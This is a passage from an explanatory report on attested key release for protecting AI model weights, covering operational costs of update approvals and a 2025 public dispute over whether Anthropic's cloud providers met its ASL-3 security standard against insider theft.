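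The actual time also depends on storage and decryption speed, and using several channels in parallel would shorten it. Even the worst case in the table matters little for a server that restarts once a month, because 11 minutes is less than 0.03% of the month. It matters more for a service that adds servers when demand rises, since customers may have to wait or the owner may have to keep spare servers running.

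### The work of approving updates

Attested key release also costs staff time, because each change to the measured software produces a new hash that someone must review and approve. Suppose an owner updates the serving stack twice a week, runs it on three server configurations with different measurements, and requires two people to approve each hash. That comes to:

2 × 52 × 3 × 2 = 624 approvals a year

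Each approver would have to check six hashes every week and might eventually approve them without looking closely. The owner could automate the routine checks, but would then depend on the security of the automation.

Anthropic's design reduces the number of approvals by keeping most of the inference server outside the trusted part. The trusted loader appears to the rest of the system as a "virtual accelerator". The inference server sends it encrypted data and commands, and the loader decrypts the data, runs the calculation on the real accelerator and returns an encrypted result. Engineers can change the untrusted software as often as they like because it never handles unencrypted weights. The loader also doesn't depend on a model's architecture, so a new model doesn't necessarily need a new loader.

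If only the loader needed approval, and it changed four times a year, the same owner would have 24 approvals instead of 624. But the programs that run on the accelerator handle unencrypted weights, so they would still need review and a signature from the build server. An owner who often rewrites these programs to make the model faster would still have many changes to review.

Updates can also cause outages. During a gradual update, the release policy has to accept both the old and the new measurement, or some servers that restart will be refused the key. On rented machines, the cloud company may change the firmware on its own schedule. In the test by Li and colleagues, an automatic update to a boot menu made the verifier withhold a key. An owner with thousands of servers would need to try each change on a few first and keep someone available to approve an urgent fix.

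### Did Anthropic's cloud providers meet its security standard?

A public argument about Anthropic shows what an AI company might gain from attested key release. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the attackers it covered included corporate espionage teams.

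Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise ("RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contained the standard). The argument has four steps:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
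3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
4. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, so Anthropic does not meet it.

The third step relied partly on Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs. Habryka pointed out that most of the paper's recommended measures were not standard practice in data centres, and took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's providers had not fully adopted them. He did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and guessed there was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

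#### Anthropic's reply

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships, but Anthropic's May 2025 report says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access.

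Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead answered that the scenario fell outside the standard. Eight days before announcing ASL-3, Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Karnofsky thought the term could cover people at partner companies who have authorised access. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, and said his main concern with models of that capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

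Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, instead of the 50 to 100 a reader might expect. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the standard's definition was about access to the systems, which a data-centre executive could have without permission to see the weights.

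The wording supports Habryka. The footnote defining insider risk is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the change refers to the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. But a poor definition does not show that the weights were easy to steal. Habryka inferred the weakness from the number of data centres and from general practice. Anthropic kept the details of its arrangements private, so outsiders could not tell whether the providers' controls would have stopped such a team.

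#### How the standard reads now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the disputed list of attackers is no longer in it. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but does not say whether they must withstand a cloud provider's executives. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this promise among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

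Anthropic's safety roadmap still uses the phrase "highly protected against most attackers." It says the company hopes and expects its measures to meet that goal, but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This commitment is easier to keep than the 2025 standard and harder for an outsider to test.

For more dangerous models, the policy recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 across the industry, but does not promise that Anthropic will reach it alone. In explaining the policy's rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost, but that the strongest protections might be impossible without collective action. Under the recommendation for models that can automate AI research, companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google, which hosts Claude and competes with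 it, joined such a regime, this recommendation would not require Anthropic to defend its weights against Google.

#### What attested release could have settled

Attested key release could have let Anthropic answer part of Habryka's argument with evidence. If Anthropic ran the key broker itself, and the TEE covered the accelerator as well as the processor, a provider's administrator could not read the weights from a disk or through the hypervisor. Anthropic could have published the release policy and let an auditor confirm that only servers that met it received the key. But in 2025, Anthropic still relied on its providers to secure the hypervisor.

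Habryka also suggested that a provider might secretly redirect a new Claude server to a different machine. A broker that checks each processor against a list would detect one that isn't on it. This works only if the provider cannot add machines to the list, so the list cannot be a registry that the provider maintains.

The central step in Habryka's argument would still have held, because an executive who can send a team to open an approved server can use the kind of physical attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. It would also have been impossible to determine from attestation evidence whether that executive counts as an "insider".

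Anthropic may instead reduce its dependence on other companies' data centres. In October 2026 it added goals for physical security in data centres and for securing the underlying machines, because it was building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers. It aims to complete most of its list of security improvements by July 2027. In its own data centres, it could control the cameras and access records that Habryka doubted it had elsewhere. Copies of Claude that Amazon, Google or Microsoft provide to customers from their own servers would remain exposed to those companies.
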